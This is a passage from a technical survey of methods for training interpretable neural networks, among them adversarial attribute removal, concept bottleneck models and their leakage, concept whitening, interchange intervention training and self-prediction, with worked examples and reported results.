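θ_y ← θ_y − μ ∂L_y/∂θ_y

θ_d ← θ_d − μλ ∂L_d/∂θ_d

These updates differ from ordinary gradient descent only in the minus sign before λ in the first line. A gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary produces that sign. The layer passes activations forward unchanged and multiplies the gradient by −1 on the backward pass. In the first version of the method, in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014), the layer multiplies the gradient by −λ instead.

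For a worked example, suppose that neuron h₁ should carry the tone of a sentence but not its tense, and that the encoder currently computes h₁ = s₁ + b·s₂ with b = 1. The adversary multiplies h₁ by a weight u = 2 and turns the result into a probability that the sentence is in the past tense. Take a past-tense sentence without a positive tone, s = (0, 1), set μ and λ to 1, and ignore the task loss. One update then goes as follows:

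1. The encoder outputs h₁ = 1. The adversary's score is 2 × 1 = 2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.88.
2. The sentence is in the past tense, so the adversary's loss is −ln 0.88 = 0.13.
3. The gradient for u is −0.12. The adversary descends it, and u rises to 2.12.
4. The gradient for b is −0.24. Ordinary descent would raise b to 1.24 and make tense easier to read. The reversal layer turns the gradient into +0.24, so b falls to 0.76.
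5. On the next pass the score is 2.12 × 0.76 = 1.61, and the probability drops to 0.83.

The adversary has improved but still does worse, because the encoder changed more than the adversary did. In a full update, the task gradient also acts on b and pulls it back up if tense helps with the task.

A bound on the error in the new domain motivates the method. The bound adds the error in the old domain to a measure of how well a classifier can tell the domains apart, estimated as 2(1 − 2ε), where ε is the error of a trained domain classifier. This measure is zero when the classifier performs at chance (ε = 0.5). But the bound also includes the lowest combined error that any single classifier can reach on both domains, so hiding the domain doesn't help if films and books call for different answers. In a small test, Ganin and colleagues trained a network with 15 hidden neurons to separate two interlocking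 crescents of points, then tested it on the same crescents rotated by 35 degrees. The adversarial network classified all the points in both versions correctly, while an ordinary network made errors on the rotated crescents.

### What a new classifier can still recover

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) tested whether an attribute is gone when the adversary's accuracy is at chance. After adversarial training, they froze the encoder and trained a new classifier to predict the attribute from its outputs. The main tasks were to predict a tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user, and the attributes to hide were the writer's race, gender and age. Both the tasks and the attributes were balanced, so guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy.

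In the experiment on sentiment and race, the adversary finished at 49.0 per cent. The new classifier reached 56.0 per cent, although it had the same architecture and training data. On 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, the figure was 59.7 per cent.

| Task and hidden attribute | Recovery without an adversary | Recovery after adversarial training | Change in task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
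| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4% to 64.7% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2% to 81.5% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5% to 75.6% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7% to 72.5% |

Adversarial training removed more than half of the recoverable signal in the first row, but only a small part of it for gender and age. Using five adversaries reduced the recovery of race from the sentiment encoder to 54.8 per cent, but with ten the network could no longer learn the task. Larger adversaries did not reduce the recovery of race in that setting. New classifiers could recover the attributes even from the training tweets, so Elazar and Goldberg ruled out the explanation that the encoder had removed the attributes from those tweets and merely failed to generalise.

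They call the gap surprising. It probably arises partly because the adversary has to keep adjusting to an encoder that changes at every step. If b in the example above moved from 0.1 to −0.1, the adversary's rule would be backwards, although h₁ would carry as much information about tense as before. A new classifier trained on the finished encoder would learn the opposite rule.

Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, including Elazar, narrowed this result in a follow-up, *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (2019). They repeated the gender and age experiments and then applied the new classifiers to other collections of text. After adversarial training, the gender classifier scored 53.7 per cent on held-out tweets from the original collection, 50.7 per cent on tweets from another collection and 49.3 per cent on hotel reviews. Even with encoders trained without an adversary,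 the classifiers mostly failed to carry over to other collections, and the score for age fell from 67.9 per cent on the original collection to 51.0 per cent on hotel reviews. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the classifiers had learned accidental patterns in one sample. They didn't retest race, which had shown the largest leak, and that leak had persisted in a test on new tweets. A fair test of removal therefore needs both a new classifier and new data.

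Removing an attribute from one part of a representation can also separate two attributes, if another part keeps the removed one. In *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms by Obstructing Classifiers*, Anand and Xu tried this on images of handwritten digits in three colours. They split an autoencoder's latents in half and alternated between training the autoencoder and searching for the direction in each half that best revealed the unwanted attribute. They then removed that direction with a projection, so that the first half would keep only the digit and the second only the colour.

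With five latents in each half, a linear classifier predicted the digit from the digit half with 74 per cent accuracy and the colour from the colour half with 99 per cent. It also predicted the colour from the digit half with 48 per cent accuracy (chance is about 33 per cent) and the digit from the colour half with 39 per cent (chance is about 10 per cent). Anand and Xu interpret these results as a high degree of disentanglement. The remaining signal is unsurprising because they deleted only one direction from each half, and ten digits can differ along as many as nine directions. With two latents in each half, accuracy on the unwanted attribute fell to chance, but accuracy in predicting the digit from the digit half was only 42 per cent.

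### Concept bottleneck models

Another approach is to specify what a unit should represent, rather than remove what it shouldn't. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived an older design in which a network first predicts a set of human-named concepts and then predicts its answer from those concepts alone. In one task, the network graded the severity of arthritis in knee x-rays, and the concepts were ten findings that radiologists look for, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. An encoder g predicts the concepts ĉ = g(x) from the x-ray x, and a second network f predicts the grade ŷ = f(ĉ) from those concepts.

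To convert an ordinary network, one resizes a layer so that it has one unit per concept and adds a concept loss:

L = L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(x), cⱼ)

Here y is the true grade and cⱼ the true value of concept j. The first loss penalizes wrong grades, and the second penalizes units that don't match their concepts. Koh and colleagues call using both losses together joint training. In sequential training, the encoder learns from the concept loss alone, and f then learns from the encoder's predictions. In independent training, f learns from the true concepts and receives predicted ones only after training.

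| Model | Error in knee grade (scale 0 to 3) | Error in bird species |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |

The second task was to identify 200 species of birds from photographs, with 112 attributes such as wing colour as concepts. The bottleneck did not worsen predictions on the x-rays, but it lowered accuracy on the birds by 2 to 7 percentage points. The x-rays are a favourable case, since radiologists use these findings to assign the grade. The concepts were also easier to read from the bottleneck than from a standard network. The bottleneck got 3 per cent of the bird attributes wrong, while linear probes on the standard network got 9 per cent wrong.

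The main attraction of a concept bottleneck model is that a person can correct its concepts while using it. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, she can overwrite that unit, and the model recomputes the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concepts with the recorded true ones. Replacing two of the ten lowered the error in the knee grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3. They also tested a network with the same concept loss but no bottleneck. It identified birds slightly better than the standard network, with an error of 16.2 per cent, but editing its concept predictions would not change its answer, which doesn't depend on them.

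Replacing a model's predicted concepts with the true ones can also increase its error. This happened to a slight degree in Koh and colleagues' joint x-ray model when they set λ to 0.01, because the network had learned to use its concept units for something other than the concepts.

### Giving concepts an axis without a bottleneck

A concept bottleneck makes every prediction from the chosen concepts alone, so the list of concepts must be complete. Two other methods reserve directions in a layer for the chosen concepts and leave the rest of the layer free to represent anything else the task needs.

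*Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020), by Chen, Bei and Rudin, replaces a batch normalisation layer, a standard component that rescales each unit separately. The new module subtracts the mean activation μ and multiplies by a matrix W chosen so that all units have variance 1 and no two are correlated. That is the whitening step. It then rotates the result. If ψ(h) = W(h − μ) is the whitened activation and q₁, q₂ and so on are the new axes, all at right angles, the rotation maximises

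Σⱼ (average of qⱼ · ψ(h) over examples of concept j)

The two-neuron layer shows why both steps are necessary. Suppose that half of all sentences are positive, half are in the past tense, and the two properties are independent. Then h₁ = s₁ + s₂ and h₂ = s₁ − s₂ are already uncorrelated, since their covariance is the variance of s₁ minus that of s₂. Whitening centres and stretches them but leaves tone and tense mixed. The activations stay white under any rotation, so the labelled examples are needed to choose one. The sum above is at most 1.41 along the neuron axes, and a 45-degree rotation raises it to 2. The new axes then hold 2s₁ − 1, which depends only on tone, and 2s₂ − 1, which depends only on tense.

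The next layer can adapt its weights to the new axes, so accuracy should change little. In experiments, image recognition accuracy stayed on par with the original network's after the module replaced one batch normalisation layer. The method assumes that uncorrelated axes suit the concepts. If positive sentences were usually in the past tense, no two uncorrelated axes could match tone and tense exactly. Uncorrelated axes can also depend on one another nonlinearly.

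Concept anchoring is lighter. The developer picks a few important concepts and assigns each a fixed point or direction a in the representation before training starts. A small penalty then acts only on examples with the concept's label:

L = L_task + λ · (average of |h − a|² over labelled examples)

The task loss determines where all other examples settle. The labels can be sparse and noisy because the penalty only has to bias the representation early in training, while it is still forming. For instance, an autoencoder can be trained to compress colours into four numbers, with red anchored at (1, 0, 0, 0) and pure red labelled only about half the time. Further penalties draw vivid colours towards a plane and keep different colours apart. The hues then form a wheel in that plane, with red in its assigned place and the others spaced around it, although only red was anchored.

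Colour is an easy case, however, because hues already form a circle, and no comparable structure is known for concepts such as malice or deceit. Anchoring also determines where labelled examples go but does not keep other information out of the same direction. It is not yet known whether such light supervision is enough for language. Steerling-8B, a language model from 2026, instead uses concept supervision throughout pretraining.

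### How a correct concept can carry a hidden message

Leakage is the main objection to concept-based models. A concept loss trains a unit to predict its concept but doesn't stop the unit from carrying other information. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy. Its concepts are features of the tumour seen under the microscope, such as its grade, which measures how aggressive it looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not among the concepts.

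Suppose that patients need intensive treatment if the tumour is high-grade or has spread, and that the biopsy image contains some trace of the spread. The model could then output these values for the concept "high-grade":

| Tumour | Not spread | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Low-grade | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| High-grade | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Reading values above 0.5 as "high-grade" gives the correct concept label for every patient. The final layer recommends intensive treatment for values above 0.2, and its recommendations are also always correct. But a doctor who looks at the concept can't see why two patients with low-grade tumours get different advice. More seriously, if the model misclassifies a low-grade tumour that has spread as high-grade and the doctor corrects this by setting the unit to 0, the model no longer recommends a treatment that the patient needs.

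Researchers disagree about whether all leakage is bad. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) distinguishes task leakage, in which the input helps to explain the answer beyond what the concepts do, from concept leakage, in which one concept carries information about another. An example of task leakage is a photograph that shows whether a red, edible object is an apple when the concepts "red" and "edible" don't settle it. The paper describes task leakage as a useful way to make up for missing concepts if the developer controls it well, but concept leakage as always unacceptable. Parisini and colleagues consider leakage of information about the task more damaging, because this information directly improves the model's accuracy and training therefore favors encoding it in the concepts most strongly.

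### Measuring leakage

Parisini and colleagues measure both kinds by comparing the learned concepts with the true ones. Let I be mutual information and H entropy. The concepts-task leakage (CTL) of concept i is

CTLᵢ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; y)/H(y) − I(cᵢ; y)/H(y))

CTL is the share of the uncertainty about the answer that the learned concept removes, minus the share that the true concept removes. In the biopsy example, suppose that spread and high grade each occur in half the patients, independently of each other. Three quarters of patients then need intensive treatment, so H(y) is 0.81 bits. The true grade removes 0.31 bits, a share of 0.38. The learned concept determines the treatment completely, so its share is 1 and CTL is 0.62.

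Interconcept leakage (ICL) makes the same comparison between pairs of concepts:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)))

Subtracting the second term matters because real concepts often occur together. A learned "bone spur" concept that helps predict "narrowed joint" counts as leaking only if it does so better than the true bone spur label does. A model's overall CTL and ICL are averages over its concepts.

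Ordinary accuracy can fail to reveal leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on images of coloured 3D shapes, with λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.01. Both predicted every concept and every answer correctly. When the team replaced the predicted concepts with the true values, the λ = 0.1 model still got every answer right, but the λ = 0.01 model's accuracy fell to about 33 per cent. The leakage scores clearly distinguished the two models.

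Across eight data sets, including the bird photographs and a set of skin lesions, CTL correlated significantly with the accuracy lost under such replacement, with coefficients between 0.49 and 0.84. ICL's correlation was usually somewhat weaker. Both scores were close to zero, as they should be, for "hard" models, which train the two stages independently and round each concept to 0 or 1 before using it. An older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score, gave the same models substantial values. CTL is computed one concept at a time, so it would miss information that two units carry only in combination. Both new scores also require true concept labels.

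### What causes leakage and what reduces it

Parisini and colleagues then varied one design choice at a time. Weak concept supervision was the clearest cause of leakage, which fell as λ rose but never reached zero. When λ was about 10 or more, some models failed to learn the task or began to leak more again.

Missing concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons, and strong supervision didn't reliably prevent it. A final layer too simple for the task increased leakage in 7 of 9. If the answer depends on a combination of two concepts and the final layer can only add them, the encoder has to compute the combination and store it in a concept unit. This counts against the common practice of choosing a linear final layer because it is easy to read, since the complexity may only move into the encoder, where nobody looks for it.

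The format of the concepts also affects leakage. Models that passed unbounded scores to the final layer leaked more than models that passed probabilities, and even a probability can carry far more information than a yes-or-no concept needs. Concept embedding models allow the most extra information. They compute two vectors for each concept, one for its presence and one for its absence, and pass on a mixture weighted by the concept's probability. Because the vectors are computed from the input, they can carry almost any information about it. Earlier work on the bird photographs had removed up to 90 per cent of the concepts from such models with essentially no loss of accuracy, which suggests that the named concepts contributed little to the predictions.

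In concept embedding models, stronger supervision increased the leakage between concepts. These models often respond well to corrections because their training includes random corrections. On two of five data sets, the vector a correction would select had become more informative about the answer than the one it would discard. A good response to correction is therefore poor evidence that a model uses its concepts as labelled.

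Parisini and colleagues advise developers to first train several final networks of increasing complexity on the true concepts alone. If none is accurate, the list of concepts is incomplete, and the developer needs more concepts or a different kind of model. On the bird data, keeping only 22 of the 112 attributes lowered the best accuracy of these networks from 100 to 84 per cent. If at least one network is accurate, the next steps are to choose a concept format no richer than the labels and to tune λ with the leakage scores. Another option is to add a channel for the missing information, but the model may then rely mostly on that channel for its predictions. Koh and colleagues had already warned that correcting a concept no longer has a clean effect with such a channel, because the channel may carry the same concept.

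*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) changes the training objective instead. Its Minimal Concept Bottleneck Models predict each concept from its unit, as usual, and also predict each unit from its concept. In the biopsy example, the best guess for a low-grade tumour would be 0.2, halfway between 0.05 and 0.35, with a squared error of 0.0225 for each patient. Training can bring this error to zero only by giving all low-grade tumours the same value. The unit then no longer encodes whether the cancer has spread, and the model gives some patients the wrong treatment until someone adds that concept to the list.

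## Interventions and self-prediction as training signals, 2021 to 2026

A concept loss trains a unit to hold the right value but doesn't control how later layers use it. Researchers can train this use too, by changing the unit during a forward pass and penalising the network if its output doesn't change as it should. Other methods train the network to predict its own activations or the effects of damage to its parts. These methods need no outside description of how the network should work, but they do little to make it separate its features.

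### Interchange intervention training

An interchange intervention runs a network on one input, the base, but replaces part of the activations with those that the network computes from another input, the source. Researchers first used such swaps to analyse finished networks. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, turned them into a training method, interchange intervention training (IIT):

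1. Choose a causal model, which is a small program with named intermediate variables.
2. Align each variable of interest with a part of the network, such as a group of neurons.
3. Pick a base and a source, and make the same swap in the causal model and in the network.
4. Penalise the network if its output differs from the causal model's.

Let C(b; V ← s) be the causal model's output on base b when variable V takes the value it has on source s. Let N(b; Π(V) ← s) be the network's output after the matching swap, where Π(V) stands for the neurons aligned with V. The loss is

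L_IIT = Σ Loss(C(b; V ← s), N(b; Π(V) ← s))

with the sum running over pairs of inputs (b, s). It can be added to the ordinary task loss.

For example, a causal model might add three numbers as (a + b) + c, with a + b as its intermediate variable. The base input (1, 2, 3) gives 6 and the source input (4, 5, 6) gives 15. Replacing the base's a + b with the source's gives 9 + 3, so the correct output is 12.

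Now suppose that a network adds up two neurons,

h₁ = a + b + k·c

h₂ = (1 − k)·c

The network returns the right sum on every input for any k, so the task loss can't determine k. After the swap, h₁ is 9 + 6k and h₂ is 3 − 3k, so the output is 12 + 3k, while the target is 12. The squared error, 9k², is zero only when k = 0, in which case h₁ holds only a + b.

The choice of pairs matters because some pairs don't reveal errors in what h₁ and h₂ hold. If h₁ held a + c and h₂ held b, the same swap would still give the correct output, 10 + 2 = 12, because all three numbers rise by 3 from the base to the source. With the source (4, 5, 7), the correct output is still 12, but this network returns 11 + 2 = 13.

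Gradients flow through the copied activations into the source run and through the others into the base run, so weights below the swap can receive an update from each. Geiger and colleagues illustrate the effect of one such update on a network that computes the logical "and" of x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. Its neurons are

h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂

h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂

and it returns "true" if their sum is above 1. It answers all four inputs correctly. But if one runs it on (0, 1) and takes h₁ from (1, 0), the sum is 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95 and the network returns "false". The causal model now has two true values and returns "true".

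The network got 6 of the 32 possible swaps wrong, so its interchange intervention accuracy (the share of swaps on which it agrees with the causal model) was 81.25 per cent. A single update on one of the failing swaps raised this to 100 per cent, but each neuron kept its weight of 0.05 on the other neuron's input. Perfect interchange accuracy therefore allows some mixing, as long as it is too weak to change an answer.

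### Results on three tasks

In the first of Geiger and colleagues' three experiments, an image network received four handwritten digits in a grid. It had to report the top-right digit if the top-left digit was 0 to 3, the bottom-left digit if it was 4 to 6, and the bottom-right digit if it was 7 to 9. Certain digits never appeared in certain positions in the training images but did in the test images. The team divided an early layer of the network into quadrants and aligned each with the digit in the same quadrant of the image.

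| Training method | Test accuracy | Test interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0% | 20.6% |
| Predicting each digit from its quadrant | 0.0% | 20.5% |
| Extra images made by swapping digits | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| IIT, swaps within a position only | 0.1% | 16.9% |
| IIT, swaps between positions too | 93.9% | 94.9% |
| The same IIT, plus predicting each digit | 96.0% | 96.6% |

All six networks classified at least 99 per cent of the training images correctly. The second method, which resembles a concept loss because it trains each quadrant to reveal its digit, did not help by itself. IIT also failed until it included swaps between positions, which give the later layers digits in places where the training images never had them. Swapping pieces of the images creates similar new combinations, and this reached 90.9 per cent accuracy. Most of the gain therefore probably comes from the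 new combinations, and the swaps inside the network add about three points.

In the second experiment, a network read a command and a map, then produced the actions that take an agent to the right object. Geiger and colleagues split a representation of 75 numbers into three blocks of 25, one each for the object's size, colour and shape. They split another of 100 numbers into two halves, for the horizontal and vertical distance to the object. They tested the network on cases missing from training, such as "yellow square" when it had seen only yellow circles and red squares.

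| Training method | New colour combination | New size combination | New direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 56.0% | 41.7% | 0.0% |
| Predicting the variables | 76.9% | 39.5% | 0.0% |
| IIT | 74.1% | 65.7% | 0.3% |
| Both | 80.4% | 74.8% | 14.7% |

The figures are averages over three seeds. IIT's largest improvement over standard training was on new size combinations, but on new colours it did no better than simply predicting the variables. Even the combined method failed on most commands that required a new direction.

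The third experiment shows most clearly that a network can behave correctly without having the correct internal structure. The language model BERT classified whether one sentence entails or contradicts another, and the causal model for this task first computed the relation between two phrases. With IIT, BERT came close to 100 per cent on both ordinary and interchange accuracy when this relation was aligned with layer 6 or later. With extra training sentences instead, its answers were perfect but its interchange accuracy was very low, which means it had solved the task without representing the relation in the part of the network aligned with the causal model.

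### What zero loss guarantees

Geiger and colleagues prove that the causal model is a causal abstraction of the network if the IIT loss is zero over all pairs of inputs and a zero loss on a pair means that the two outputs match. Causal abstraction here means that matching swaps in the causal model and the network always give the same output. The proof follows from the loss being a sum of terms that cannot be negative. If the total is zero, every term is zero, so the outputs match on every pair.

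This guarantee depends on covering all the pairs, which is rarely practical. The 500,000 training examples in the sentence task form 250 billion ordered pairs, but Geiger and colleagues used one million, drawing 20 sources for each of 50,000 bases. Zero loss on a sample leaves the other pairs untested, along with any kinds of input missing from the training data. How the team paired the examples also affected performance.

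The guarantee also takes the alignment as given, but training may never get near zero loss if the alignment is poor. In the digit task, IIT worked only if each quadrant lay directly above its digit, and aligning the variables with layers closer to the output did not work. In the navigation task, the choice of alignment substantially affected how well the network performed on new cases.

A probe is a poor guide to this choice, since it can succeed where the model doesn't use the property. In their paper on *pyvene*, a software library for interventions, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) looked for gender in the language model Pythia-6.9B, using prompts such as "Sarah walked because", which the model should continue with "she". A linear probe identified the gender with 100 per cent accuracy at almost every layer and word position. The team then froze the model and trained a direction at each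 place, so that swapping activations along it between a male and a female name would switch the pronoun. This worked in far fewer places than the probe did.

Zero loss also does not show that the causal model is correct. If the program for the adder computed (a + b) − c, a network with zero loss would compute the same wrong answer.

### Penalising effects from the rest of the network

IIT swaps only the parts of a network that have a counterpart in the causal model. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, point out that the other parts may still affect the output. Their example is a three-node network that should compute 3x + 2, with only one node aligned. This can go wrong if the aligned node holds 3x + 2, the other two hold x and −x, and the output adds all three.

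On x = 1 this network returns 5 + 1 − 1 = 5, which is correct. Taking the aligned node's value from x = 4 gives 14 + 1 − 1 = 14, which is also correct, so the IIT loss is zero. But taking only the second node's value from x = 4 changes the output to 5 + 4 − 1 = 8, even though that node supposedly has no role.

Strict interchange intervention training (SIIT) adds a loss for such cases:

L_strict = Σ Loss(y_b, N(b; U ← s))

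Here U is an unaligned part of the network and y_b is the correct output for the base. In the example, the squared error is (8 − 5)² = 9. SIIT combines this strictness loss with the IIT loss and the ordinary task loss. Gupta and colleagues gave the IIT and task losses a weight of 1 and the strictness loss a weight between 0.4 and 10, depending on the task.

SIIT and plain IIT were compared on 16 small algorithmic tasks. Each causal model was itself a transformer (the usual architecture for language models) compiled from a short program, so its circuit, the subset of components and connections that carries out a behaviour, was known exactly. Both methods trained new networks until they agreed with the causal model on every aligned swap in the validation data. Parts outside the circuit still often changed the output in the IIT networks but had little effect in the SIIT networks.

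The result depends on the kind of intervention. When Gupta and colleagues replaced activations with their average, again only the circuit mattered, but when they set activations to zero, parts outside it mattered too. Researchers widely regard zeroing as unreliable, but a more direct explanation is that the strictness loss allows an unaligned part to contribute a constant, which zeroing removes. That contribution also has to stay constant only on inputs like those in training.

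SIIT separates the roles of whole attention heads and layers rather than the features within them. Each network that Gupta and colleagues trained carried out one small algorithm, and they note that such networks have too few features to show superposition. They built the networks to test methods for finding circuits, which requires knowing the circuits in advance. SIIT has no obvious training target for a language model, because there is no complete causal model of what a language model does.

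### A test on blood glucose

Experts have already worked out causal models in medicine. Esponera and Cinà (2025), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction*, used a simulator of type 1 diabetes to train networks that predict blood glucose 30, 45, 60 and 120 minutes after breakfast. The simulator tracks 13 quantities, such as the glucose in the stomach and the insulin in the liver. The main network had one module for each quantity, and the connections between them followed the simulator's equations.

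The simulator contains feedback loops and the network had none, so Esponera and Cinà compressed the simulator's time steps into one and deleted the terms that closed the loops. On this simplified simulator, IIT gave a lower error than standard training at all four times, averaged over ten seeds. Its mean squared error was lower by 96 (mg/dL)² at 60 minutes and by 128 (mg/dL)² at 120 minutes. However, the ranges of the two methods overlapped, and the study has no significance tests because of its small sample.

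When Esponera and Cinà added IIT using the regular simulator, none of the four network designs improved on every measure at all four time points. The best of the IIT networks had 1.4 to 2.7 times the squared error of the best published models, although those models were tested on different and sometimes easier test sets. All the patients were simulated.

The clearest benefit was that a developer can see which parts of the physiology the network has captured poorly. Each swap targets one variable, so the IIT loss can be broken down by module. The loss was highest for the modules that represent glucose in the blood, in other tissues and under the skin.

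Esponera and Cinà warn that IIT aligns a network with its causal model even if that model is wrong, a risk in their own experiment because they knew their model was incomplete. Without the feedback loops, the simplified simulator produces somewhat different glucose levels, though still within clinically acceptable limits. The improvement on that simulator was therefore in predicting altered physiology.

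### Networks that predict their own activations

Self-prediction needs neither a causal model nor concept labels. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, gave classifiers extra outputs that had to predict the activations of one of the network's own layers. If a₁ to aₙ are those activations and â₁ to âₙ the predictions, the loss is

L = w_c·L_c + (w_s/n) Σᵢ (âᵢ − aᵢ)²

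where L_c is the classification loss and w_c and w_s set the two weights. Training can lower the second term by improving the predictions or by making the activations easier to predict. Premakumar and colleagues expected the second effect to make networks simpler.

They tested this on handwritten digits, small colour photographs and film reviews, with ten runs of each design. They measured complexity by the spread of the final layer's weights, where a narrower spread means more weights are close to zero, and by the real log canonical threshold, an estimate of how many parameters effectively matter near the trained solution. Both measures were generally lower with self-prediction. The threshold usually fell further as w_s rose, but it is hard to calculate, and the team chose the estimation settings partly by eye.

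The simpler networks were about as accurate or slightly less accurate on the images, and slightly more accurate on the film reviews. In the two smallest digit networks, with 64 and 128 hidden neurons, the highest values of w_s interfered so much with the main task that the networks failed to learn it.

The cause of the simplification is also uncertain. In the digit networks, the output layer receives the same activations that it has to predict, so it could predict them perfectly by copying them. Training still made the networks simpler, although self-prediction did not strictly require it.

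A simpler network isn't necessarily a disentangled one, and Premakumar and colleagues didn't test whether features became easier to separate. There is little reason to expect this from the self-prediction loss. In a linear layer, rotating the activations and the predictions together leaves the squared error unchanged, so separate features and a rotated mixture of them get the same loss.

*Mental causation in a physical world* (Ohmura and Kuniyoshi, 2024), which is mainly about how a mind could affect the brain that produces it, uses a different kind of internal feedback. Its network encodes an image of a coloured letter in two parts. One operation replaces the first part with that of another image, and a second operation does the same for the second part. After each operation, the network decodes the result into an image and encodes it again. An extra loss penalises any difference in the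 outcome when the order of the two operations is reversed.

If one part held only the letter and the other only the colour, the order wouldn't matter. The median difference was 0.000176 with the extra loss and 0.056 without it. But the loss would also be zero if the first part held the whole image and the decoder ignored the second. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi report only the difference, so their experiment doesn't show whether letter and colour became separate.

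### Learning from damage to the network

In self-prediction, a network learns to predict its own activations in normal operation. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (Tomaszewski, August 2026) proposed self-interventional learning, in which a system damages its own components, records the effects and learns to predict the effects of damage it hasn't tried. This method is meant to find the structure already in the network, unlike IIT, which imposes a structure that a researcher has chosen.

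The main experiments used artificial networks of 24 components with known roles. Three components were critical. Six more formed three redundant pairs, in which either component could do the job alone, and another six formed three synergistic pairs, in which both were necessary. The remaining components were replaceable, standby, weak or useless. The learning system received no information about these roles.

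For an intervention I, let p₀ and p_I be the network's output probabilities before and after the damage. The effect is

C(I) = average of (p₀ − p_I)² / variance of p₀

For a pair of components i and j, the interaction is

J(i, j) = C(i and j) − C(i) − C(j)

If removing either of two redundant components alone has no effect but removing both has an effect of 0.3, J is 0.3 − 0 − 0 = 0.3. If two components work only together, removing either one has the same effect as removing both, and J is 0.3 − 0.3 − 0.3 = −0.3. Scoring each component alone can't distinguish a redundant component from a useless one, since removing either has no effect.

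In one experiment, the system always observed the removal of each component on its own, and Tomaszewski varied how many of the 276 possible pairs it also removed. Going from 4 pairs to 56 reduced the mean error on untried pairs, averaged over 30 seeds, from 0.0335 to 0.0148 and raised the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects from 0.63 to 0.88. A heuristic for choosing informative pairs did no better than choosing them at random.

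In a separate experiment with 20 seeds, the method got the sign of the interaction right for 58 of 60 redundant pairs, but for only 18 per cent of synergistic ones. Its ranking of synergistic pairs was not significantly better than that of a simple rule that adds up the effects of single removals. Tomaszewski did not determine whether the choice of interventions, the description of the pairs or the predictor was at fault.

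The simple rule also had a much lower average error than the learned predictions over all the untried pairs (0.004 against 0.027), because most pairs hardly interact. Its error was higher on pairs that Tomaszewski had selected for their strong interactions (0.054 against 0.028). When the system had to choose which two components to switch off with the least harm, using the learned predictions was clearly better than choosing at random, but not significantly better than using the simple rule.

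Tomaszewski also applied the approach to repairing damaged image classifiers. On pictures of clothing, repairs chosen with a learned predictor gave 0.55 percentage points higher accuracy under damage than repairs chosen by direct trials with the same budget. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the difference was 0.03 points over 82 seeds, with a confidence interval from −0.31 to 0.37. Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, beat the learned repairs on CIFAR-10 by 4.4 points.

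Self-interventional learning produces a model of the network's structure but does not by itself separate features. In the experiments with known roles, a separate predictor was trained while the network's weights stayed fixed. Its predictions could show a developer that two components back each other up, so that ablating only one would be misleading. Changing this redundancy would require another training objective.

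### How later layers change what earlier layers can find

A training signal at one layer also reaches the layers below it and can change which features they learn. Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues call this effect backward coupling and published a theory of it in *Neural LoFi with Backward Coupling* (October 2026).

On each example, the gradient for a neuron's incoming weights is the product of the network's error, the neuron's effect on the output, and the neuron's inputs. While the later layers are untrained, the neuron's effect on the output is roughly the same for every example, so the neuron mainly learns features that correlate with the label on their own. Once the later layers have learned something, the neuron's effect varies between examples, which increases some examples' contribution to the gradient or reverses its sign.

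In a simplified version of the argument, Z and S are independent features that each equal 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the label contains the term Z·S. A later layer has already learned Z from another part of the label.

| Z | S | Label term Z·S | Label term × S | Label term × Z × S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
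| Average | | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The label term has no average correlation with S, so an earlier layer trained on the label alone gets no signal about S. If the later layer's response multiplies the signal by Z, the correlation becomes 1 and the earlier layer can find S.

Dandi and colleagues built a harder task on this principle, the "deep staircase", in which S depends on a hidden combination of lower-level features. A network trained one layer at a time learned the visible features but missed the hidden ones, while a network with all layers trained together learned both. For the settings of their experiment, the theory predicts that learning the visible features takes on the order of d^2.5 examples and learning the hidden ones d³, where d is the number of input dimensions. For d = 100, that is about 100,000 and one million examples, ignoring constant factors.

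The general theory describes the boundary between a lower representation z and an upper layer. Let g be the sensitivity of the output to the upper layer's inputs, and y the label. The matrix

A = average of y · g · zᵀ

then determines which features grow early in training. Each of its singular pairs joins a lower feature to an upper response, and the leading pair maximises the average of label × response × feature, for features and responses of limited size. Neither has to predict the label alone. For instance, a texture such as fur might help only in combination with a detector for eyes or ears. Growth is exponential at a rate proportional to the singular value, so when one pair has grown tenfold, a pair with twice its singular value has grown a hundredfold.

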